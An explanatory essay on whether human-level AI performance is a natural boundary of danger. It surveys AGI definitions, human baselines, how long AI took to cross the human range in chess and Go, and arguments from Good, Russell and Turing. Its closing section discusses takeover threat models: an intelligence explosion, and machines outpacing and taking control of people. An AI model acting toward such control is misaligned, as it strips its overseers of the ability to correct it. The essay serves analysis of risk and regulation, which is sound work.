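# Whether human-level performance marks a natural boundary of AI danger

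## What "human level" means and what a natural boundary would be

Human-level AI performs as well as people do on the same tasks. Several proposals would prohibit AI at or above that level. In September 2026, for instance, two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such a rule sets a prohibition line, a level of capability above which nobody may build or deploy a system. Its drafters need to justify putting the line there rather than somewhat lower or much higher.

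People who think about AI risk disagree on whether human-level performance marks a natural boundary of danger. Some regard the ability of the best human as an arbitrary point on a continuous scale, with little bearing on danger. Others think that danger changes once a system exceeds every human, because people can then no longer check its work, correct it or compete with it. A third group ties danger to particular capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and thinks that comparing AI with people is mostly a distraction. Some of the disagreement comes from people using "human level" and "natural boundary" in different senses.

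### Which humans?

At least four yardsticks are in circulation:

- a typical adult;
- a trained expert, meaning someone who does the task for a living;
- the best living person at each task, whose performance is called peak human ability (a system that beats it is superhuman at that task);
- humanity working together, meaning the best that a large and well-organised group of people can do.

A mathematics contest shows how far apart these are. FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to questions that challenge even Fields Medallists. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, held at MIT to get a human baseline. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, split into eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems.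 OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, the leading AI system on the benchmark at the time, scored 22%, or about five problems. That beat the average team but fell short of the teams' combined score, which counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it.

Now hold the four yardsticks against the same problems. A typical adult would presumably score close to zero. The average team stands in, roughly, for the trained expert, and it came out somewhere below 22%. The combined score is a rough substitute for the best person in each field, though only the best among forty people in one sitting, and it came out above 22%. Humanity working together gets 100% more or less by construction, since somebody had to write each problem along with its answer. So a single system on a single test was above human level by two of the yardsticks and below it by the other two. (The machine's score is long out of date.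 The spread among the people is what matters here.)

If "human level" means matching the best person in each field, no individual human meets it. The best number theorist alive, for example, is not also the best tax lawyer. A system that equalled peak human ability at every task would therefore be far more capable overall than any one person.

Peak human ability is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would then compare each score with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A moderate sample is enough to estimate the median well, and a larger one can do the same for the 99th percentile. The maximum is harder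 to estimate because it depends on who happens to take the test. Burnell and colleagues note that its uncertainty is difficult to quantify, and that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. A law against AI that "exceeds every human" would therefore require regulators to identify the point in the range of human performance that testing measures least reliably.

### AGI and superintelligence

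Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds all people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of both differ, largely because people use different measures.

The less demanding definitions of AGI set the bar at an ordinary or educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with tests that psychologists use on people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, defines AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the "Competent" level in an earlier DeepMind scheme called Levels of AGI. But in that scheme, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, "Competent" means the 50th percentile of *skilled*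 adults. The next levels are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level, "Superhuman", is above everybody. The median adult is far worse at professional tasks than the median skilled adult. Most adults, for example, cannot read a chest X-ray. Even at the 99th percentile, a system would still be worse than a thousand people in a profession of 100,000.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The term has financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announces AGI and a panel of experts verifies the announcement.

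The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a much higher bar in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He adds that no human has this type of intelligence, which resembles what a large collection of top experts would have if combined. His full AGI is thus close to what others would already call superintelligence, a word he reserves for a system that outperforms collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues likewise require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Sanders uses a lower bar, comparing AI with individuals rather than groups. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he described superintelligence as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. In an unrelated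 use of the term, President Trump has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre distrusts the term "human-level AI" for two reasons. First, people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work, so there is no single level for a machine to match. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, which correlate only imperfectly in people and may correlate quite differently in machines. Even if each ability had a defined human level, an AI system would be far above it in some abilities and well below it in others.

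Aguirre proposes three properties instead of one scale. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person's input or supervision. Generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A chess program has superhuman intelligence, in this sense, at one task and almost no generality. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject but leaves every action to its user has generality without much autonomy. Aguirre wants to prohibit systems that combine high levels of all three, a combination he called unique to humans in March 2025. He accordingly takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence".

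Aguirre's scheme improves on "human level" because it separates systems that the older phrase lumps together, but it still compares AI with people. He describes his grades of AI as points along continuous spectra, without sharp divisions, yet places full AGI where all three properties match or exceed top human capability. He defends the labels by arguing that they correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society, which is the claim in dispute.

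### The human yardstick moves

Even if a legislature wrote one of the four yardsticks into law, the threshold would still change over time. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance is a moving target because people with better technology, schooling and textbooks can do more. They take this to the absurd conclusion that people could in theory reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence to do it.

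Their remedy is to tie each definition to a fixed date. They define AGI by the median performance of individuals today. An ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must finish perhaps ten times sooner. They also consider a definition that needs no date, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the result. They drop it, partly because the bar could be very high if people with AI tools keep finding something to add.

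The same difficulty arises in ordinary testing, where testers must decide whether the human gets a calculator. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to take each test under the same conditions, including the same access to external tools. They also want to evaluate an AI system together with its built-in tools, and they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a computer. If a prohibition defines "human" as a human with current tools, including AI assistants, then every improvement in AI may raise the legal limit on AI. If it means a human with no tools, a pocket calculator exceeds the limit at arithmetic, and the law has to rely on a generality requirement to avoid banning it.

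Better tools and schooling change how well people score on a test, and people also change their minds about which tests matter. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability that had seemed uniquely human. Chess, for example, lost much of its standing as a proxy for thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

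### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now exceed the best people at some tasks and still fall short of people at others. Among this year's results, Genewein and colleagues list a system that found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, citing OpenAI, its developer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks and that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Because mathematicians are publishing a growing share of work done with AI, the human standard for comparison is changing too. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. Genewein and colleagues, who set the bar only at the median human,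 describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, cites 2025 test results that showed high proficiency in knowledge-heavy domains but critical deficits in long-term memory storage, though newer systems have since replaced the ones tested.

### Three things a natural boundary could be

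Someone who calls human level a natural boundary may mean that a machine's abilities change in kind as they pass the human peak, much as water changes at its boiling point. If so, progress should look different on either side of that point. There might be a jump, a plateau, or a kind of problem-solving that appears only above it.

The claim may instead be that the chance or scale of serious harm rises sharply at human level. This requires no change in kind in the machine. A river rising steadily behind a levee does almost no damage until it reaches the top, and then does a great deal. On this view, the levee is people's ability to check AI systems and compete with them, so its height depends on people.

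Or the claim may only be that a prohibition works best with its line at human level. Laws often draw lines where there is no natural boundary. People don't suddenly become competent to vote when they turn eighteen, but a voting age has to be some number, and eighteen is easy to check and widely accepted.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Ability could change in kind past the human peak while danger stayed flat, if the only new ability was proving theorems that a simple program can verify. The levee has a sharp rise in danger without a change in kind, and the voting age is a useful rule with neither. Even if danger rose sharply exactly at human level, the rule might need to apply earlier, just as an evacuation order has to go out while the water is still some way below the top of the levee. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A benchmark curve that runs smoothly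 through peak human ability is evidence against a change in kind but provides very little evidence about danger.

The right human comparison also depends on the danger in question. If the worry is that people cannot check a system's work, the system should be compared with the people who do the checking, who are usually trained experts but rarely the best in the world. If the worry is about jobs, it should be compared with the typical worker in each trade. If the worry is that a system could overpower governments, it should be compared with humanity working together, which is a far higher bar. Someone can show that danger rises steeply at one of these levels and then, without anyone noticing, use that finding to justify a line at another.

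## The case that peak human ability is an arbitrary point on a continuous scale

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, describes two ways of drawing intelligence as a line. The everyday version runs from the village idiot to Albert Einstein, since everyone a person meets falls between them. Yudkowsky's version starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point and extends far beyond any human.

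Distance along his line represents how much two brains differ in design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design. A chimpanzee's brain differs from both of theirs by far more. If this is the right way to measure, the best human thinker marks only the upper limit of one species, and there is no particular reason why a machine moving along the line would slow down, speed up or change in character there.

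The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a critical review of the book, Davis (2014) reports that Bostrom concluded from it that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to man than from the average man to Einstein. In a talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, Bostrom also says that AI progress won't stop at the human level, this time using the physicist Edward Witten instead of Einstein. In his account, AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then a chimpanzee after many more years, then the village idiot, and "a few moments later" it is beyond Witten.

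Bostrom also gives a reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. In a passage from his book, reproduced on the quotation website organism.earth, he calls humans the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that humans filled that niche because they got there first. A species that starts building a civilisation as soon as it is clever enough will probably be close to the minimum intelligence required, so its abilities are no guide to the upper limit of intelligence.

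Not everyone accepted the drawing. Yudkowsky recalls showing it at a conference in 2006 to Douglas Hofstadter, who said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap. He had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets, and those were what he expected to find at the right-hand end. (He concedes that drawing conclusions from fiction is a fallacy.)

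A better explanation came up in the comments on the essay's original post at the blog Overcoming Bias. Anna Salamon pointed out that the line could measure either how much effort it takes to design a mind or what the mind can accomplish. The gap between chimpanzee and human is obviously larger than the gap between village idiot and Einstein in design effort, because evolution took so much longer to cross it. This is less obvious for accomplishment, since Einstein produced general relativity while the village idiot and the chimpanzee produced no physics. A reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, granted the point in part. He still doubted that the two scales would diverge as much as the commenters thought, because accomplishments also depend on how a society sorts people. He suggested that if a virus killed enough clever people to shift the whole distribution of ability downwards, the next generation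 would still have physicists, including some people who would have managed a McDonald's in the old world.

Both scales matter for a prohibition, and two levels of ability can be close on one scale but far apart on the other. Design effort affects how quickly developers will get from one level to the next, while accomplishment affects how much harm a system could do at each level.

### Why human ability stops where it does

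*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about a possible intelligence explosion, describes human intelligence as a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" left by evolution. Its argument is based on physical limits that apply to brains but not to computers.

One limit on human ability is the speed of the brain's signals. They travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at 75 metres per second or less. A machine can pass signals at roughly the speed of light, about four million times faster. Because its signals are slow, a brain cannot quickly carry out any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it compensates by doing many things at once. Computers can do many things at once and also run long sequences.

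Human brains are also limited in size because a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's birth canal. This restricts how many neurons a human can have, whereas engineers can make a computer large enough to fill a building.

Energy also limits the human brain, which runs on roughly twenty watts. A brain that used much more would need more food and would have trouble getting rid of the heat. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that physical limits constrain human brains very tightly, whereas developers can supply a machine with far more energy without damaging it. A large data centre already draws millions of times as much power as a brain.

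*Plenty of Room Above Us* also lists the ability to inspect and edit one's own thinking. People have almost no access to the procedures their brains follow, and can at best use tricks such as memorising a list by imagining its items in the rooms of a familiar house. This part of the case has aged less well, because it assumed developers would build machines around explicit rules for weighing evidence. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose inner workings their developers struggle to read. Developers can still copy, enlarge or retrain a network, which they cannot do with a person.

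Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks that speed and size matter less than Bostrom supposes. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, he writes, the slower one can do everything the faster one can if the user will wait ten times as long. This is true of what the two machines can eventually work out, but it matters less when the user cannot wait, as in a timed chess game.

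None of this makes peak human ability an upper limit. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk that sets out the premises behind the worry about AI, includes the premise that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. It compares intelligence with speed. The cheetah is the fastest land animal evolution has produced, but an ordinary motorcycle can overtake one. Chess programs, calculators and several of the systems in the previous section already outperform the best humans at what they do. This part of the argument is therefore well supported, and even Davis calls the comparison between Einstein, the village idiot and the mouse "true and important".

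### Passing human level is different from racing through it

People often conclude from Yudkowsky's line both that AI progress will not stop at human level and that AI will almost immediately cross the human range, the span between the weakest and the best human performance at a task. Bostrom's train metaphor combines the two conclusions, since the train passes through the station at full speed without stopping.

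*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, illustrates the claim that AI could pass through the human range quickly. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander once found this convincing. The physical limits on brains explain why a machine can surpass people, but not how quickly it would do so. The claim about speed needs the further premise that human brains are so alike that anyone who can build a poor one can very nearly build a great one.

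Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts rejects this premise in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which do hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl. The slow cars have something broken, such as a fuel tank, but they already contain almost all of the design work for a fast car, and an afternoon of repairs would make them fast. Somebody building a car from scratch might look at the yard and conclude that once the new car can crawl, it will soon be fast too. But the new car contains none of that design work, so getting it from a crawl to rocket speed could take two centuries.

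In Grace's biological version of the argument, harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of these mutations impair thinking, the balance between the two processes will always leave some people much cleverer than others. That spread would exist whether a better brain was easy to design or nearly impossible, so it isn't evidence for either. As an extreme example, Grace notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass those of living people.

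One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace agreed and said her point was that similar structure isn't enough. The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design, as a healthy brain is a better copy than an impaired one. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at the time was the best anyone knew how to build, and it would be strange for a field that received so much effort to have an excellent design but only broken examples of it.

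Her answer looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Much of the progress since then has come from training broadly similar neural networks with more data and computing power, which is fairly close to what the reader had in mind. But that progress has taken years and a great deal of money, so it was not a quick repair.

Davis adds that the last stretch could be slow because researchers know less about the thinking that made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, since there is so little of it to study. He and Grace show that nobody can infer from the similarity of two brains how long AI will take to cross the human range, though they don't show that the crossing will be slow. The remaining evidence on how long it will take is the historical record.

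### How long the crossings have taken

AI Impacts has dated AI's crossing of the human range for a handful of tasks. The table gives its results, along with the human benchmark used for the top of the range, because that benchmark varies a good deal.

| Task | AI enters the human range | AI reaches the top | Time taken | What counts as the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | highest human rating on record |
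| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | level with the world champion |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | top-ranked player in the world |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years | a strong professional |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below specialists | 2016 | about 20 years | a group of eight specialists |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | one trained annotator |

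The early dates are shaky. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace takes the 1957 starting point from a book that gives no source for it. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), she relies partly on informed guesses by a man who wrote a successful Go program. The draughts date depends on what counts as winning. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses the 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, and won none before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer.

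In StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, AI had not reached the top of the human range by 2018. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, labels that year's result "superhuman" in a table, but the human opponent ranked about thirteenth in a professional season. When the same system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, later reached the game's Grandmaster rank, 50 to 100 people could still beat it, according to HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*.

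The medical case covers only a small part of the human range, since most people cannot diagnose eye disease from a photograph at all. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Google's 2016 system scored 97.5% and 93.4%, matching the eight ophthalmologists who took the same test. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the interval as about ten years, but its dates are twenty years apart. Either way, going from slightly worse than a specialist to roughly as good as one took at least a decade.

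Image recognition is the only task in the table where AI crossed the human range quickly, and it has the weakest evidence about human performance. The task is to name what a picture shows within five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner score on five people, including some of the researchers, whose median error rate was 19%. The expert score comes from a single annotator who had learned many of the categories and had an error rate of 5.1%. A neural network beat the beginners in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and another beat the annotator in 2015 with 4.5%. Nobody competes seriously at labelling pictures, so a gifted person who trained for years might do much better, and the true crossing time would then be longer.

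Machines have crossed the human range slowly in some other skills and quickly in others. Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) reports that backgammon programs took about two decades, and it names arithmetic among the few skills in which machines went from below human level to above it within years. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that AI needed only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level on the quiz show Jeopardy! to surpassing the best champion. The group would be surprised if the full progression from beginner level took less than a decade.

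Progress can also be much faster near the end than the overall time suggests. Alexander gives the dates for Go. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had accepted a large handicap. As of September 2015, no program had publicly beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. AI took most of the thirty years to reach the level of a strong amateur, but only about six months to go from the level of a professional to that of one of the best players alive.

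AI may be crossing the human range faster in research mathematics than it did in any of the board games. ChatGPT often got school arithmetic wrong when OpenAI released it in November 2022. By 2025 a model could beat the average team in Epoch AI's contest, and by August 2026 some mathematicians were crediting AI with a substantial contribution to their preprints. A typical adult could not make such a contribution after years of trying. These results suggest that AI went from the level of a schoolchild to that of a useful colleague in about four years, though they don't show when it passed, or will pass, the best mathematicians.

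### What happened in chess when machines passed the best human

Chess has the longest and most detailed record, because players and programs have ratings. The Elo system turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as nothing. Two equal players have an expected score of 50% each. With a 400-point advantage, the exponent is −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. With an 800-point advantage it is 99%. After each game, a player who has done better than the formula predicted gains points and one who has done worse loses them.

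A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of around 800, an average player around 1500 and a professional around 2200. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating on record, 2882, in 2014. Chess engines had already reached that level in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902. Under the Elo formula, Rybka's 20-point lead over Carlsen at his best gives it an expected score of about 53%, and an engine rated 20 points below him would have an expected score of about 47%. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the expected score changes smoothly as an engine passes the best human.

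The pace of progress shows no break at the human peak either. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* records that the Swedish list began in 1984 with a top engine rated 1631, so engines gained about 58 points a year up to 2006. The leading engine had reached 3558 by July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. If anything, progress slowed slightly after machines passed the best humans. By 2020 the gap to Carlsen's record was 676 points, for an expected score of 98%, and it had built up gradually over fourteen years. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess now than ever before.

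Engine and human ratings are hard to compare because engines earn theirs mainly against other engines, and people earn theirs against other people. The rating formula uses only differences, so adding 100 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions about games between engines unchanged, but it would move the date at which engines passed the best human by nearly two years. Other evidence gives different dates. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, although a single match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. Engines may also have raised the human peak, since Grace thinks Carlsen's record would probably be lower if he hadn't been able to learn from them. So even for a game with decades of records and a precise formula, it is hard to say within several years when machines passed the best human, though the slope of the engine curve doesn't depend on that date.

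Chess also looks nothing like Yudkowsky's drawing, because its equivalents of the village idiot and Einstein are very far apart on the Elo scale. About 2,080 points separate a beginner from Carlsen, and by 2020 engines had reached 3558, another 676 points higher. Human players therefore spanned about three-quarters of the range between a beginner and those engines. There may be much more room above 3558, since Elo ratings have no known upper limit.

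### Why the human range might be so wide

Alexander considers several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's reasoning with AI Impacts' data. He starts with Grace's explanation, harmful mutations, and finds it plausible that they make people differ. But he is still puzzled by the size of the differences, because he thinks the gap between a mouse and an average person must still be immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

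Human brains, which evolved for tasks such as moving through trees, may play chess very inefficiently. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one from Minecraft blocks. It performs a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. If brains play chess in a similarly roundabout way, weak players would be using almost none of their brain's power and masters a good deal more, which would produce an enormous range of skill among nearly identical brains. The theory also fits arithmetic. Driving is harder for it to explain, because driving depends on recognising objects and moving around them, which brains evolved to do. Yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the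 best.

An AI system may also be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its average falls in the human range. Self-driving cars had quick reflexes and never got lost, but they coped poorly with ice or animals on the road. Alexander is surprised that the average falls in the human range so often. Similarly, when human level is defined by a long list of skills, Grace (2015) notes in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that an AI system that finally had every skill would be well past human level in many of them. According to a report on AI forecasting from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, AI could therefore seem to "woosh" past some definitions of human-level intelligence, unless the skills most useful for improving AI are the last to arrive.

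Alexander's favourite explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even small variations among humans are large in absolute terms. He invents a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human on it is much cleverer than a chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. If it took five years to build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, it could take another fifty, at the same steady pace, to get past Einstein. He compares humans to whales, writing that two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

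Alexander's biological evidence is weak, as he admits. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. He says this is about the same as the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. But chimpanzee brains measure between 275 and 500 cubic centimetres, so the gap is at least 550, and he understates it a little in his theory's favour. Brain volume is also a poor guide to intelligence.

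Direct measurements of how much people differ in ability give mixed results. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion cites a 1935 survey by the psychologist David Wechsler, which compared roughly the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with an absolute scale, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times better than the worst.

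Another participant found a small study from the 1960s that, unusually, measured people and other primates on the same scale. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the quickest humans 138. The gap between the slowest and quickest human groups was about 620 trials, and the gap between the slowest humans and the monkeys was about 710. In Yudkowsky's drawing, the human gap would be tiny. However, the slowest humans were small children, so the study is little evidence of how much adults differ from one another.

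Training probably explains a good part of the disagreement. A thousand years ago the median person could not write, and schools changed that without changing innate ability. A reader of Grace's work made the same point about chess, where the best players are both clever and extremely well practised. People may also choose competitive games because practice makes such a difference in them. If so, crossing times for chess and Go overstate how long a machine would take to cross the range of raw human intelligence. For a prohibition line, though, the range of trained performance is arguably the relevant one, because proposals compare machines with what people can do and include no way to measure talent before education.

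### Whether general AI will cross faster

Most recorded crossings of the human range involve narrow systems, particularly in board games. Grace starts by assuming that a general system made of many skills, each moving slowly through the human range, would also move through it slowly. She then gives reasons why it might not.

A later paper, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30 to 50% of chess engines' gains to computing power and the other 50 to 70% to better algorithms. So progress in chess did not depend mainly on faster computers, and it differs less than Grace allowed for from progress in general AI, which depends on better methods or more data.

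Human thinking may also benefit more from extra computing power than chess programs do. A chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware doubles. Grace estimates the equivalent gain for brains in several steps. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling corresponds to about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to roughly two of intelligence. One author's unsupported guess is that this would add 300 points in chess. If that is right, an AI that worked as brains do could go through the human range five to ten times faster than chess programs did for the same growth in hardware. Grace describes every link in this chain as problematic. The chain extrapolates from small differences between people to a brain twice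 the normal size, which is larger than anyone has had.

Alexander's favourite theory also has an alarming implication. If evolution made humans much cleverer than chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but fairly easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. AI Impacts accepts that its crossing times would be a poorer guide if AI began to improve itself.

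General-purpose chatbots come closer to a direct test. Since about the end of 2022, they have been able to discuss almost any subject better than many adults. Nearly four years later, they still don't meet Genewein and colleagues' median-human bar for AGI. That is already far longer than a few moments, though so far much less than the 49 years that chess took. On present evidence, the fairest guess is that general AI will take years to cross the human range, with uneven progress across skills and possibly a sudden spurt near the top, as in Go.

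### What an arbitrary point means for a ban

Suppose a legislature had banned chess engines rated above 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating and the highest any human has reached. An engine rated 2880 would be legal and one rated 2884 illegal. Against Carlsen at his peak, the legal engine would have an expected score of 49.7% and the illegal one 50.3%. Against a professional rated 2200, both would be expected to score about 98%. If strong chess engines were dangerous, the legal one would already pose nearly all of the danger.

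The same reasoning applies to AI in general, if its abilities also grow smoothly. Being slightly below the human peak does not make a system safe, because a system slightly worse than the world's best engineer is still better than almost every engineer, and its owner can run thousands of copies day and night.

Chess also gives no reason to expect disaster just above peak human ability. Engines have surpassed Carlsen by hundreds of rating points without hurting anyone. But chess is a forgiving example because losing a game does little harm, and anyone who thinks danger depends on people's ability to keep control will want a different test. Davis questions more generally whether greater intelligence must bring greater power. He notes that brains grew enormously before humans evolved, yet no animal gained anything like human power over the world as a result. Bostrom expects a superintelligence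 to compare with people as people do with mice. Davis asks whether it might instead compare with people as an elephant does with a mouse.

If the human peak is arbitrary, any particular limit on AI capability needs some other justification, and the time AI takes to cross the human range becomes important. If the crossing took decades, regulators could watch systems improve, look for harm and move the limit as they learned. If it took six months, as it did between professional and champion level in Go, a system could be well under the limit at one test and far over it at the next. People who expect a fast crossing therefore have a good reason to stop developers well short of human level, even though they think nothing special happens there. Davis doubts that the crossing will be fast, but he too has no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research "far short of human intelligence".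 He writes that something can always go wrong, and that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence with no moral sense.

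## The case that danger changes once AI exceeds every human

People who think that danger changes at human level argue that safety depends on the difference in ability between a system and the people who must manage it. They can accept that chess engines overtook Magnus Carlsen without a jump, and that machines will pass the human peak in other abilities just as smoothly. An otherwise arbitrary level of ability can matter because of how it compares with people, much as one height of a river matters because the levee ends there. On this view, the threshold would rise if people became more capable, and fall if they forgot how to do work they had handed over to machines. The several arguments for such a threshold don't all put it in the same place.

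### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", which sets the bar at the cleverest person rather than a typical one. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage containing his definition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

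Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. But later writers took the passage containing his proviso as a warning, because the proviso implies that people will have to ask the machine itself how to control it once it surpasses everybody.

His argument also gives a reason to care about the best human designer. As long as some people design AI better than AI does, progress depends on them, and they can slow it by stopping work. Once AI surpasses the best of them, it can progress without their help.

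However, the argument doesn't depend on most of Good's definition. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing AI would be enough, even if it wrote bad poetry. It might not even have to surpass everyone at design, because a developer could speed up research by running many copies of a machine that was only a competent researcher.

Good also assumes that the improvements will continue. Suppose the first machine-designed improvement adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20. If each improvement is instead 10% larger than the last, ability grows without limit. Surpassing the best person doesn't determine which of these happens. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold more carefully claim only that progress could accelerate once machines are better than people at designing smarter machines.

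### Russell's gorillas

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more concerned with power than with design. In an NZ Herald article about his book *Human Compatible*, he says of gorillas that "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He doesn't want people to be in the same position relative to superintelligent machines. The mathematician Alan Turing had the same worry much earlier, and Prospect quotes his conclusion that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

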